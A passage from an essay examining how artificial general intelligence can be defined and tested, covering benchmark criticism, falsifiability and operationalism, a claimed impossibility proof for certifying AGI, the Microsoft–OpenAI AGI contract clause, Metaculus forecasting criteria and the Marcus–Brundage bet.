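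*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that performance-based definitions of AGI have never met this demanding standard, because they have never required a system to face a task its designers did not anticipate. The people who claim that a system is an AGI also choose the tasks, and can add or drop some after seeing the results. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most benchmarks because players have to work out the rules of each game for themselves, but developers now know what sort of game to expect.

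### Benchmark scores and flexible competence

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus included these problems in a general objection to the *Nature* essay by Chen and colleagues. They published a short reply in the same journal, and Marcus posted the longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that the essay confuses benchmark performance with general intelligence, which they take to mean flexible and reliable competence in situations nobody has prepared the system for.

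Some of their evidence is good. They cite medical research in which models remained accurate without key information but became unstable after minor changes to the task. A model that can diagnose a patient without the necessary facts is probably relying on some other clue, as the skin-lesion network relied on the ruler.

They also cite a comparison of how people and LLMs judge the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the researchers had told them the evidence was uncertain. A benchmark that recorded only the verdicts would not have shown this difference.

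Quattrociocchi and his co-authors conclude that similar behaviour is no evidence of whether a system has judgement or can correct its own errors. That goes too far, because the researchers discovered the difference by observing more behaviour, including how confident each answer was and the reasons given for it, without examining the network's internals. The same is true of the three authors' example from animal psychology. In 1964 experimenters trained pigeons to recognise photographs with people in them, and the birds could also do this with new photographs. This doesn't mean that pigeons can reason flexibly, but the way to find out is to give them other tasks.

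The economic evidence is weaker. The reply cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from it. Firms can be slow to use a capable system, and estimates from 2025 do not describe the models of late 2026. Marcus and his colleagues also rely on economic results after criticising others for redefining AGI in economic terms, which is a little awkward.

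They say they see no evidence that any system has met the original standards for AGI. One of the definitions they cite, Legg and Hutter's, has no threshold, so it is hard to know what would count as meeting it. Their main objection, which does not depend on the original standards, is that good results on familiar kinds of task do not establish that a system can handle unfamiliar ones.

### Failures need checking too

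Chen and colleagues could reply that nobody observes a person's general competence either. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and then licenses her to drive on every road in the country. This is sensible because we know that a person who can reverse into a parking space and handle a roundabout can very probably drive across a bridge.

Mitchell doubts that we can make the same inference about AI. In people, she writes in The Yale Review, one kind of skill often predicts similar skills, but AI systems' abilities are too uneven for that. Her view is compatible with Krakauer's finding that benchmark scores correlate, because he was comparing models with one another. A model that is better than its rivals at mathematics can also tend to be better at coding, and still solve an olympiad problem but fail a problem about kiwis. His correlations help predict which of two models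 will do better on a new benchmark, but not which problem a given model will get wrong.

A surprising failure can mislead as easily as a surprising success. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare for longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them an object floating in the air. They appear to know that things fall, and may drop their toys because they cannot control their hands very well.

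The same distinction can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, but they might just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language.

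Firestone was writing mainly about image recognition. He asked whether machines see as people do, which he treats as a separate question from whether they are intelligent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to language models. Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. An LLM that hasn't been further trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer such a test in the required format, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Comparisons can also be uneven if people get instructions and practice rounds and the model gets neither.

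Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. For instance, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people can say whatever they like, so a fair comparison might limit people to the same list.

Critics can also hold a machine to a standard that real people would not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation" and argues that researchers have been much more sceptical about machines' results than about the human results they compare them with. The kiwi problem may well be an example. Some schoolchildren would probably subtract the five small kiwis too, so researchers should give the altered problems to children before concluding that humans wouldn't make this mistake.

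A model's defenders could abuse all this by blaming every failure on the format. The experiment with Nim suggests that they should have to name the obstacle, remove it and run the test again. OpenAI did this with ARC-AGI-3 when it let its models keep their reasoning between moves, and many of the failures disappeared. If somebody finds the trivial task that Toby Walsh expects, one that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, the next step is to reword it, put it in a form that Astra can handle, and try it on some eight-year-olds.

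## What makes a definition of AGI untestable, and is that a fault?

No definition of AGI can be falsified, because a definition is a decision about how to use a word. If a shop defines a large egg as one that weighs at least 63 grams, weighing an egg can refute the claim that the egg is large, but not the definition. In the same way, evidence bears on the claim that Astra is an AGI only if the definition makes clear what would count against that claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that a system can meet a definition only if it is possible to fail to meet it.

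Popper made a similar demand of scientific theories in the 1930s, arguing that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's prediction of how far the sun's gravity bends starlight met this standard, because measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have proved it wrong. Popper contrasted this with the theory of the psychologist Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. The theory fitted either case, so neither supported it. Someone who announces AGI is in Adler's position if they would have announced it whatever the models had done.

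### Five ways that testing fails

Some definitions don't specify any observation that would satisfy them. In their 2007 collection, Goertzel and Pennachin loosely described AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve various complex problems and learn to solve new ones. They did not specify the problems or how much self-understanding is reasonable, and they admitted that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) discusses Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Because yeast also adapts with limited resources, the definition needs a cut-off before anyone can use it to decide whether Astra qualifies. Wang may not have wanted one, since he was defining something that comes in degrees.

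Other definitions compare a system with humans but leave part of the comparison unspecified. A common one is "a system that can do any intellectual task a human can". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that this does not specify the tasks, what counts as ability, the resources allowed or how much failure is acceptable. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* proposes a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It clarifies that an artificial scientist can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments, but the human scientist could be anyone from a first-year doctoral student to Marie Curie.

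A comparison that doesn't specify the tasks can make a claim sound stronger than it is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim succeeds only under a definition based on task performance. One person chose the paper's definitions and did all the scoring, so other people might score them differently. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare machines with a well-educated adult, but they require the machine to match that adult on all ten abilities. The claim uses the same demanding-sounding comparison but requires only "many tasks" instead of the ten abilities.

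Majumdar thinks that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can never define AGI, because people vary too much and there is no standard set of tasks. That goes too far, because "taller than average" also depends on a population, yet anyone can test it once the population is specified.

A third problem arises when the criterion is an inner property with no agreed outward sign. In 1980 Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands, and some people now use the phrase to mean AGI. If Searle is right about the Chinese Room, perfect answers cannot establish understanding. Mistakes cannot rule it out either, because people who understand also make mistakes. Some inner criteria can still be tested. For example, Beckmann and Queloz describe the kinds of circuit that would show understanding, so researchers can look for them.

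People can also revise the threshold after each success. The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. By this definition no machine can ever be intelligent, because anything a machine does stops counting as intelligence. Few people would defend the remark as a serious definition, but some argue as if they accepted it.

A test can be replaced without changing the criterion, however. ARC Prize has twice introduced a harder benchmark as models improved. In December 2024 Chollet said that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new benchmark is another attempt to find such tasks.

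*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives sensible rules for revising a threshold. People should set the threshold in advance, record every change, make sure old results still make sense, and apply each change only to future results. An examiner could then set a harder test for the next model but could not revoke a pass already given. The same rules would stop enthusiasts from lowering the threshold after seeing what a model could do.

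Finally, a definition can be exact but impossible to compute, as Legg and Hutter's formula is. A definition that requires a machine to learn any task from data has a related problem. Suppose a learner sees the digits 1, 0, 1, 0 and has to predict the next one. If every possible continuation is equally likely, no method of prediction does better than chance. A learner can do well only because some patterns are more common than others. Majumdar concludes that a claim of general learning has to specify the tasks and how often each comes up.

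### A proof that nobody can certify AGI

Majumdar's most striking result concerns certification. He defines AGI relative to a collection of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a scoring rule, and a budget of time, memory, data and tools. The system then has to satisfy nine conditions. It must do well on most tasks, learn during a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills, cope with small changes, pursue goals, make good use of tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints. The first condition, breadth, is

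P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task drawn at random. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the system has to score at least 80% on at least 95% of the tasks.

According to his theorem, no computer program can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is an AGI in this sense by reading its code. The proof relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no single program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

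No program can correctly certify, in every case, whether another program is an AGI. Given any program X, we can write a second program that runs X to the end and then behaves exactly like an AGI. The second program is an AGI only if X finishes, so we could use a perfect certifier to find out whether X finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every X.

Majumdar assumes that each system has a finite description from which a computer can simulate it. He also assumes that AGI depends only on behaviour, so the theorem does not cover definitions that require the right inner process. Finally, he assumes that at least one possible system is an AGI and at least one is not, so nobody can use the theorem to argue that AGI is impossible.

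The proof has a gap, because Majumdar applies Rice's theorem, which is about programs that may run forever, to systems with a limited budget without explaining why it still holds. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will print 7 when given a 3. But if the programs have to stop after a million steps, anyone can run them and see. Similarly, if there are finitely many tasks and every attempt has a fixed limit on time and memory, the theorem does not hold, because an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them. The theorem might still hold for an infinite collection of tasks, but Majumdar would have to prove that separately.

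Even if the theorem is right, it has little bearing on ordinary testing. It rules out a single procedure that is correct about every possible system, but it doesn't rule out good evidence about a particular system. Similarly, no program can correctly decide for all programs whether they will finish, but it is easy to see that a program that adds two numbers and then stops will finish.

He also argues that no finite number of trials can settle the question for every possible mix of tasks, because the trials might miss a task that the system fails. This can happen, but each additional trial makes it less likely. If the system fails 6% of the tasks in a mix, ten random trials will miss all of those failures about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), and a hundred trials about 0.2% of the time.

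He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI. His own formula does not support this in general. Suppose a system may fail up to 5% of tasks and still count as an AGI, and it currently fails 2%. It would lose its status only if tasks it fails replaced about 3% of the mix. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for a system exactly at the 5% limit.

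The paper also includes a result that supports testing. When a system has adapted to a sample of n tasks, the expected gap between its average score on that sample and its average over all the tasks is at most

√(2I/n)

where I measures how much information the system has absorbed from those particular tasks. If I is 2, the gap is at most 0.1 with 400 tasks and at most 0.01 with 40,000. If the system has learned nothing from the sample, I is zero and so is the expected gap. If it has memorised the answers, I is large and the formula guarantees very little. This is a mathematical version of the usual advice to test models on questions they have not seen.

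Testers can often use a finite sample to check a requirement that covers infinitely many cases. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes testing such requirements with a manageable number of examples. It combines several simple tests so that some may catch faults that others miss. Passing would support a claim of AGI without proving it, just as evidence supports most scientific claims without proving them.

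### Do sceptics retreat before each success?

In their Nature essay, Chen and colleagues accuse some sceptics of revising their hypotheses after each new success, so that they always predict failure just beyond what machines have already done. One of their targets is the idea that LLMs are "stochastic parrots". As Erika Johnson explains it, critics claim that LLMs merely recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. This prediction can be tested, but it becomes untestable if critics decide, each time a model solves a problem, that the problem was not truly new.

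The complaint is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, scientists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries argued about hypotheses that posited unobservable things, and critics objected that people could adjust such hypotheses to fit any amount of data.

But some adjustments are good science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers used their calculations to decide where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Similarly, if a model solves a problem that a sceptic thought it could not, the sceptic may suggest that it was trained on similar problems, as long as he then says which new problems it will fail to solve.

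Some sceptics commit to a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks. If a model does the required eight and Marcus then asks for more, everyone will be able to see that he has changed the requirement.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model. It also argues that recent audits of benchmarks seriously undermine the case from rising scores. Because the position does not depend on a benchmark, its defenders do not have to move to a new one when machines pass the old one. Critics can still attack the argument about mathematics. But unless its defenders name something that no machine will ever do, machine performance cannot count against the position, even if a machine learns every job.

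The criticism Chen and his colleagues make also applies to them, in a milder form. According to Daily Nous, they accept that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being superhuman at sums. This approach is less helpful for LLMs, which are an unclear case.

They reasonably complain that industry leaders ask AI for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which we don't require of any individual person. They also think that hallucinations, slow learning and a lack of independent goals do not disqualify a model. They would presumably withdraw the claim if LLMs turned out to be as narrow as calculators, but a system could disappoint in many ways without being that narrow, so a sceptic may fairly ask what else would disqualify it.

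### Did AGI once have a testable definition?

Some enthusiasts go further and say that the field once had a testable definition of AGI, which sceptics dropped when models met it. They say people in 2010 would have recognised today's models as AGI.

Writing from the period gives this claim little support. Goertzel and Pennachin said that the term was not well defined, and Legg and Hutter's formula had no threshold. Nilsson's 2005 employment test was much clearer, and Goertzel's 2014 survey of the field quoted it as a pragmatic goal and the best that researchers could agree on at that stage. It is the closest to an accepted, testable standard, and no model has met it. Sceptics therefore did not have to abandon it to deny that AGI has arrived.

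Some people who used the term back then remember meaning something easier, a machine that could play chess, talk about the game, get bored and change the subject. Current models arguably do most of this. If that meaning was common, the enthusiasts have a point about how people used the term, but nobody seems to have turned it into an agreed test.

GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's test in 2025, and few sceptics changed their minds. Anyone who had accepted the test until then and only afterwards thought of an objection could fairly be accused of abandoning a standard because a machine had met it. But Searle and Block had rejected the test by 1981, when no program was anywhere near passing it, so the accusation doesn't apply to people who agree with them.

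### Why a concept is more than its test

One could try to avoid these problems by requiring every definition of AGI to be a test and nothing more. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed such a rule for all of science in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that saying two distant events happen at the same time has no clear meaning until somebody specifies how to compare clocks at the two places. Bridgman wanted to protect physics from more surprises like that. He wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism. Surveyors can measure a field with a rod, but astronomers have to use light to measure the distance to a star, so for Bridgman these were strictly two concepts that shared the name "length".

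Applied to AGI, his rule would make each test define a separate concept. Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 and doing well at Ng's office assignments would be two different things, and even a change of harness might create a third. This would be honest in one way, because people would have to say which test they meant. But the results of two tests could never conflict, and nobody could call either one a bad test of AGI, because there would be no AGI apart from the tests.

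The psychologist Edwin Boring took a similar view in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. By that rule, Sanghi and Dowe's small Perl program was about as intelligent as most people. Nearly everyone concludes instead that IQ tests are unsuitable for machines, which requires an idea of intelligence that is not just a test score.

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, argued that scientists want concepts that connect with one another through laws, and that a concept can be measured precisely without having such connections. As an example, he invented "hage", a person's height in millimetres multiplied by their age in years, which anyone can measure but which is useless because no laws connect it to other concepts.

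Hilary Putnam, another critic of operationalism, compared words for mental states to the names of diseases. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms, but they used the word for whatever caused those symptoms. This let them later discover that many people carry the virus without symptoms, and that other illnesses sometimes look like polio. If "polio" had meant only the symptoms, neither discovery would have made sense.

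The philosopher Edward Feser argues that people must settle what intelligence is before they ask how to detect it. Otherwise, he says, they cannot know whether their test detects intelligence or a good imitation of it.

Feser's worry is reasonable, because a bad operational definition can be worse than none. Suppose psychologists defined happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day. The measure would be precise, but it would rank flight attendants, who smile as part of their job, as the happiest people, and psychologists who relied on it would understand happiness less well than before. The danger is greater with AI, because developers who know the measure can train a model to score higher on it.

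These arguments support using a concept that no single test captures, but someone who announces that AGI has arrived should say what would have counted against that claim. Doctors could reasonably talk about polio before they had a reliable test for it, but a doctor who diagnosed a patient with polio still had to give a reason. Deutsch thinks no fixed criterion can define an AGI's successful output, yet he told Altman what would convince him.

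### How scientists learned to measure temperature

People built useful thermometers long before they knew what temperature was, which suggests that Feser has the order wrong. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how they did it.

To mark a scale on a thermometer, early makers needed things that were always equally hot. They tried the melting point of butter, the heat of the human body and the air in a deep cellar in Paris, but without a reliable thermometer they could not easily check that any of these stayed at the same temperature. They also tried boiling water, but found that its temperature varied with the air pressure and that water without dissolved air could get much hotter than usual before it boiled. Steam was steadier, and in the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society recommended using it instead.

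Two thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points could disagree in between. If the makers divided the space between those points into a hundred equal parts, a mercury thermometer would read 50 when an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26. The makers would already have needed a correct thermometer to find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got round this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, without trying to decide what temperature was. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and physicists used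 his definition to make small corrections to air thermometer readings.

This history does not support Bridgman's rule either. Scientists used rough measurements of temperature to develop a better theory, and then used the theory to improve the measurements. If they had defined temperature as whatever an air thermometer reads, they could not have used Kelvin's theory to correct the thermometers.

AGI researchers could copy Regnault's check. Two teams could independently write tests of office work from the same description. If Astra did well on one test and badly on the other, the description would not be good enough to support a verdict.

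But success with temperature does not guarantee the same for AGI. Physicists could connect temperature to pressure and volume by simple laws, and nobody has found laws like that for general intelligence. Research may also split a concept in two. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer, so scientists had to distinguish heat from temperature. Researchers may likewise need to separate breadth of skill from speed of learning. There may not even be one thing to measure. Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, noted that the Nature essay sets aside the view that general intelligence does not exist, even in people.

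### Carnap's middle course

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a method, which he called explication, for making a concept testable without claiming to have found its one true meaning. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes explication as replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one that serves a theoretical purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple.

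*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) shows why similarity to the old concept matters. Defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres would fail, however well the definition met the other three requirements, because nobody means that by intelligence. The new concept can still differ considerably from the old one if the change is useful. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower class is more useful in biology.

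Turing's account of computation is one of the most successful explications. Mathematicians had an informal idea of a procedure that someone could follow mechanically, and Turing gave them an exact concept that matched it very well. "Feasible" has been harder to define exactly. By the usual definition, a problem is feasible if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of n items qualifies, although ten items would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Computer scientists use the definition anyway because it supports a lot of good mathematics.

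A definition can also become more exact but leave out too much. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines a stage between narrow AI and AGI. A system reaches it to the extent that it performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks without settings chosen by people, such as the learning rate used in training. Kriuk calls this definition falsifiable and countable. The settings can be counted, but "competitively" and "diverse" don't specify how well the system must perform or on which tasks. A model could also do better science than any human and still fall short because an engineer had chosen its learning rate. Kriuk can define a new stage as he likes, but this would be a poor definition of general intelligence.

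Carnap's treatment of probability may be the most useful model for defining AGI. He found that people used the word "probability" in at least two ways, for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and for how often something happens in the long run. He gave each meaning its own exact definition instead of arguing about which was the real one. Researchers could do the same with AGI, using one term for a system that can do most office jobs and another for one that learns unfamiliar tasks as quickly as a person.

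Which version to use would then depend on its purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* focuses on settling public claims that AGI has arrived, which requires a clear yes or no, but it accepts that other purposes need other definitions. A forecaster might prefer one that follows a measurable trend. Someone who wants a warning in time to take precautions might choose one that a system could meet too early, because a false alarm would do less harm than a late warning.

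## What happened where people had to fix a criterion in advance?

Some people have had to write down what would count as AGI before anyone could claim to have achieved it, because money or a forecast depended on the answer. Microsoft and OpenAI put a definition in a contract, the forecasting site Metaculus wrote criteria for two questions, and Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up a list of tasks for a bet. By late 2026, AI systems had come close enough to meeting some of these criteria to show how well the criteria worked.

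### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract.

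In December 2024 The Information reported the criterion set in a 2023 agreement. According to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. "Only when" makes the profit a minimum requirement, and there may have been others, though Willison takes the profit to be enough by itself. According to The Decoder's summary of the same report, the systems must both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and produce the $100 billion.

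The figure would have been hard to apply. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so declaring AGI before then would have meant relying on a forecast of its own sales. The reported wording also sets no period, so a system that could earn $5 billion a year would qualify if one counted twenty years of profits. Still, the condition made sense for a contract because it protected investors from losing their rights before OpenAI could pay them. The parties cared about that rather than whether a machine could think.

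OpenAI had been responsible for declaring AGI, and it stood to gain from doing so. Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The new agreement also made less depend on the verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

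The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what definition it would apply. Microsoft said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 27 February 2026 that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but did not give the definition. Outsiders therefore could not have checked the panel's verdict. The Decoder points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to the panel.

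The panel seems never to have had anything to verify. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge concluded from its wording that the clause no longer applied. Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract supports their conclusion.

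Astra came out about four months later. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to declare Astra an AGI, and Microsoft would have had a reason to resist. Brockman's comments at the launch could have started a very expensive dispute between them. Even a ruling from the panel would have settled only what the companies owed each other. Microsoft could have given up its share of the revenue and still denied that Astra was an AGI.

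### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus collects forecasts from the public on questions with written rules for deciding the answer. In January 2020 it opened a question originally called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* The rules set four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. In August the site added a more demanding question, with tasks that at least some people could do. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, uses the August question's rules for its own question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

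| Question | What the system must do | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a prize for typed conversation | Plausibly met |
| First | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Plausibly met |
| First | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance test, from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SATs in its training data | Score plausibly met; training data hard to check |
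| First | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Not shown |
| Second | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans | Not shown |
| Second | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, using suitable robotic hardware | Not shown |
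| Second | Average at least 90% on a question-and-answer test by Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject | Plausibly met |
| Second | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem | Plausibly met |

Both questions require a single "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing in a game, so four specialised programs joined together would not qualify. A question can resolve when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers say confidently and credibly that it can do everything on the list. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses would vote.

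Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) described the first question as easier than full human-level intelligence, but said that any system able to succeed in such different areas would need impressive general intelligence. Metaculus later changed the title to "weakly general AI". The change was defensible because the original text already described its bar as somewhat lower than that of another question about human-level machines. But a system that meets the criteria Metaculus once described as AGI will now be credited only with weakly general AI.

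In February 2026 Ethan Mollick wrote on X that AI had met three of the first question's four criteria, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single model. GPT-3 is also a doubtful choice, because OpenAI's 2020 paper reported that it scored only about 78% on Winogrande. A current model could probably do all three, but outsiders could not easily check whether its developer had trained it on fewer than ten SATs. That rule made more sense when researchers could list what was in their training data.

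The Atari game raises a similar problem. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but those games wait for the player to move. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to time jumps past moving hazards, and a model that thinks for several seconds before each move would need someone to pause the game. The rules do not specify whether that is allowed. They also do not exclude a model that has read a walkthrough. Such a model could start with a map of all 24 rooms, which would defeat the purpose of the 100-hour limit on play. In November 2025 the estimate was April 2026 on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of play.

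The first question may still be open partly because a company gains little by testing its best model on an old exam and a 1980s video game. The second question, by contrast, has two requirements well beyond what anyone has shown Astra can do. The longest Turing test that Jones and Bergen ran lasted 15 minutes and used only text, and Astra lacks the hands it would need to build a Ferrari.

The robotic requirement could be too strict, since a system that did every office job but could not assemble the car would fail. But a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the Metaculus question being resolved by something not general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI.

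Metaculus combines the forecasts for each question into a median, the date by which forecasters think there is a 50% chance that a system will have met the criteria.

| Date of forecast | First question ("weakly general AI") | Second question ("general AI") |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
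| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The first question's median was 2036 in early 2021. It fell by more than eight years by February 2025, then changed by only seven weeks over the next 20 months. That may just mean progress went about as forecasters expected. The second question's median rose by three years during 2025 and fell most of the way back during 2026, according to Metaculus' figures.

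In October 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date for the first question would be before 23 September 2026, which had already passed, according to Metaculus. Some had probably not updated their forecasts. But the forecast could also be reasonable, because the rules use the date when a system's abilities became public, not the date when somebody confirmed that it met the criteria. For example, a judge could decide in 2028 that Astra had qualified in September 2026.

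Metaculus also asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and resolved the question as "no". After Brockman's hedged personal opinion, people would have argued over how to resolve the same question about Astra, even though a question about what a company says ought to be easier to settle than one about what its model can do.

### Ten tasks and a bet

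In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed on 30 December 2024 to bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

At those odds, Brundage would profit on average only if his chance of winning were above 10 in 11, or about 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. However, both men have pledged to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the result will only determine who chooses the charities.

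The judges have until after the deadline to rule, so the assessments below are provisional.

| Task | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about its characters and plot | Probably within reach |
| Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text | Probably within reach |
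| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious hallucinations | Probably within reach; quality is for the judges to decide |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Strong evidence from ARC-AGI-3, but only for games that wait for the player |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably within reach if the system checks its citations |
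| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by working with a non-expert | Doubtful |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Disputed, after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 |
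| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify | Close, if OpenAI's account of Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is right |

On a generous count, AI can do or nearly do six of the ten tasks. Brundage would then need two more from code, books, screenplays and discoveries. "Bug-free" is a strict standard for a program of 10,000 lines, and Astra's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were far from perfect. Even if a model wrote such a program, Brundage would still need one of the other three tasks, which hardly any people can do. A reader complained under the announcement that these tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

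The proofs show how hard the discovery task will be to judge. A mathematician and Claude worked together on the Riemann hypothesis, so the judges would have to decide how much the mathematician contributed. They would also have to decide whether proving an old conjecture shifts a paradigm. The Navier–Stokes work involved two OpenAI models. The bet's terms rule out ten "completely separate" systems but do not specify how many are allowed.

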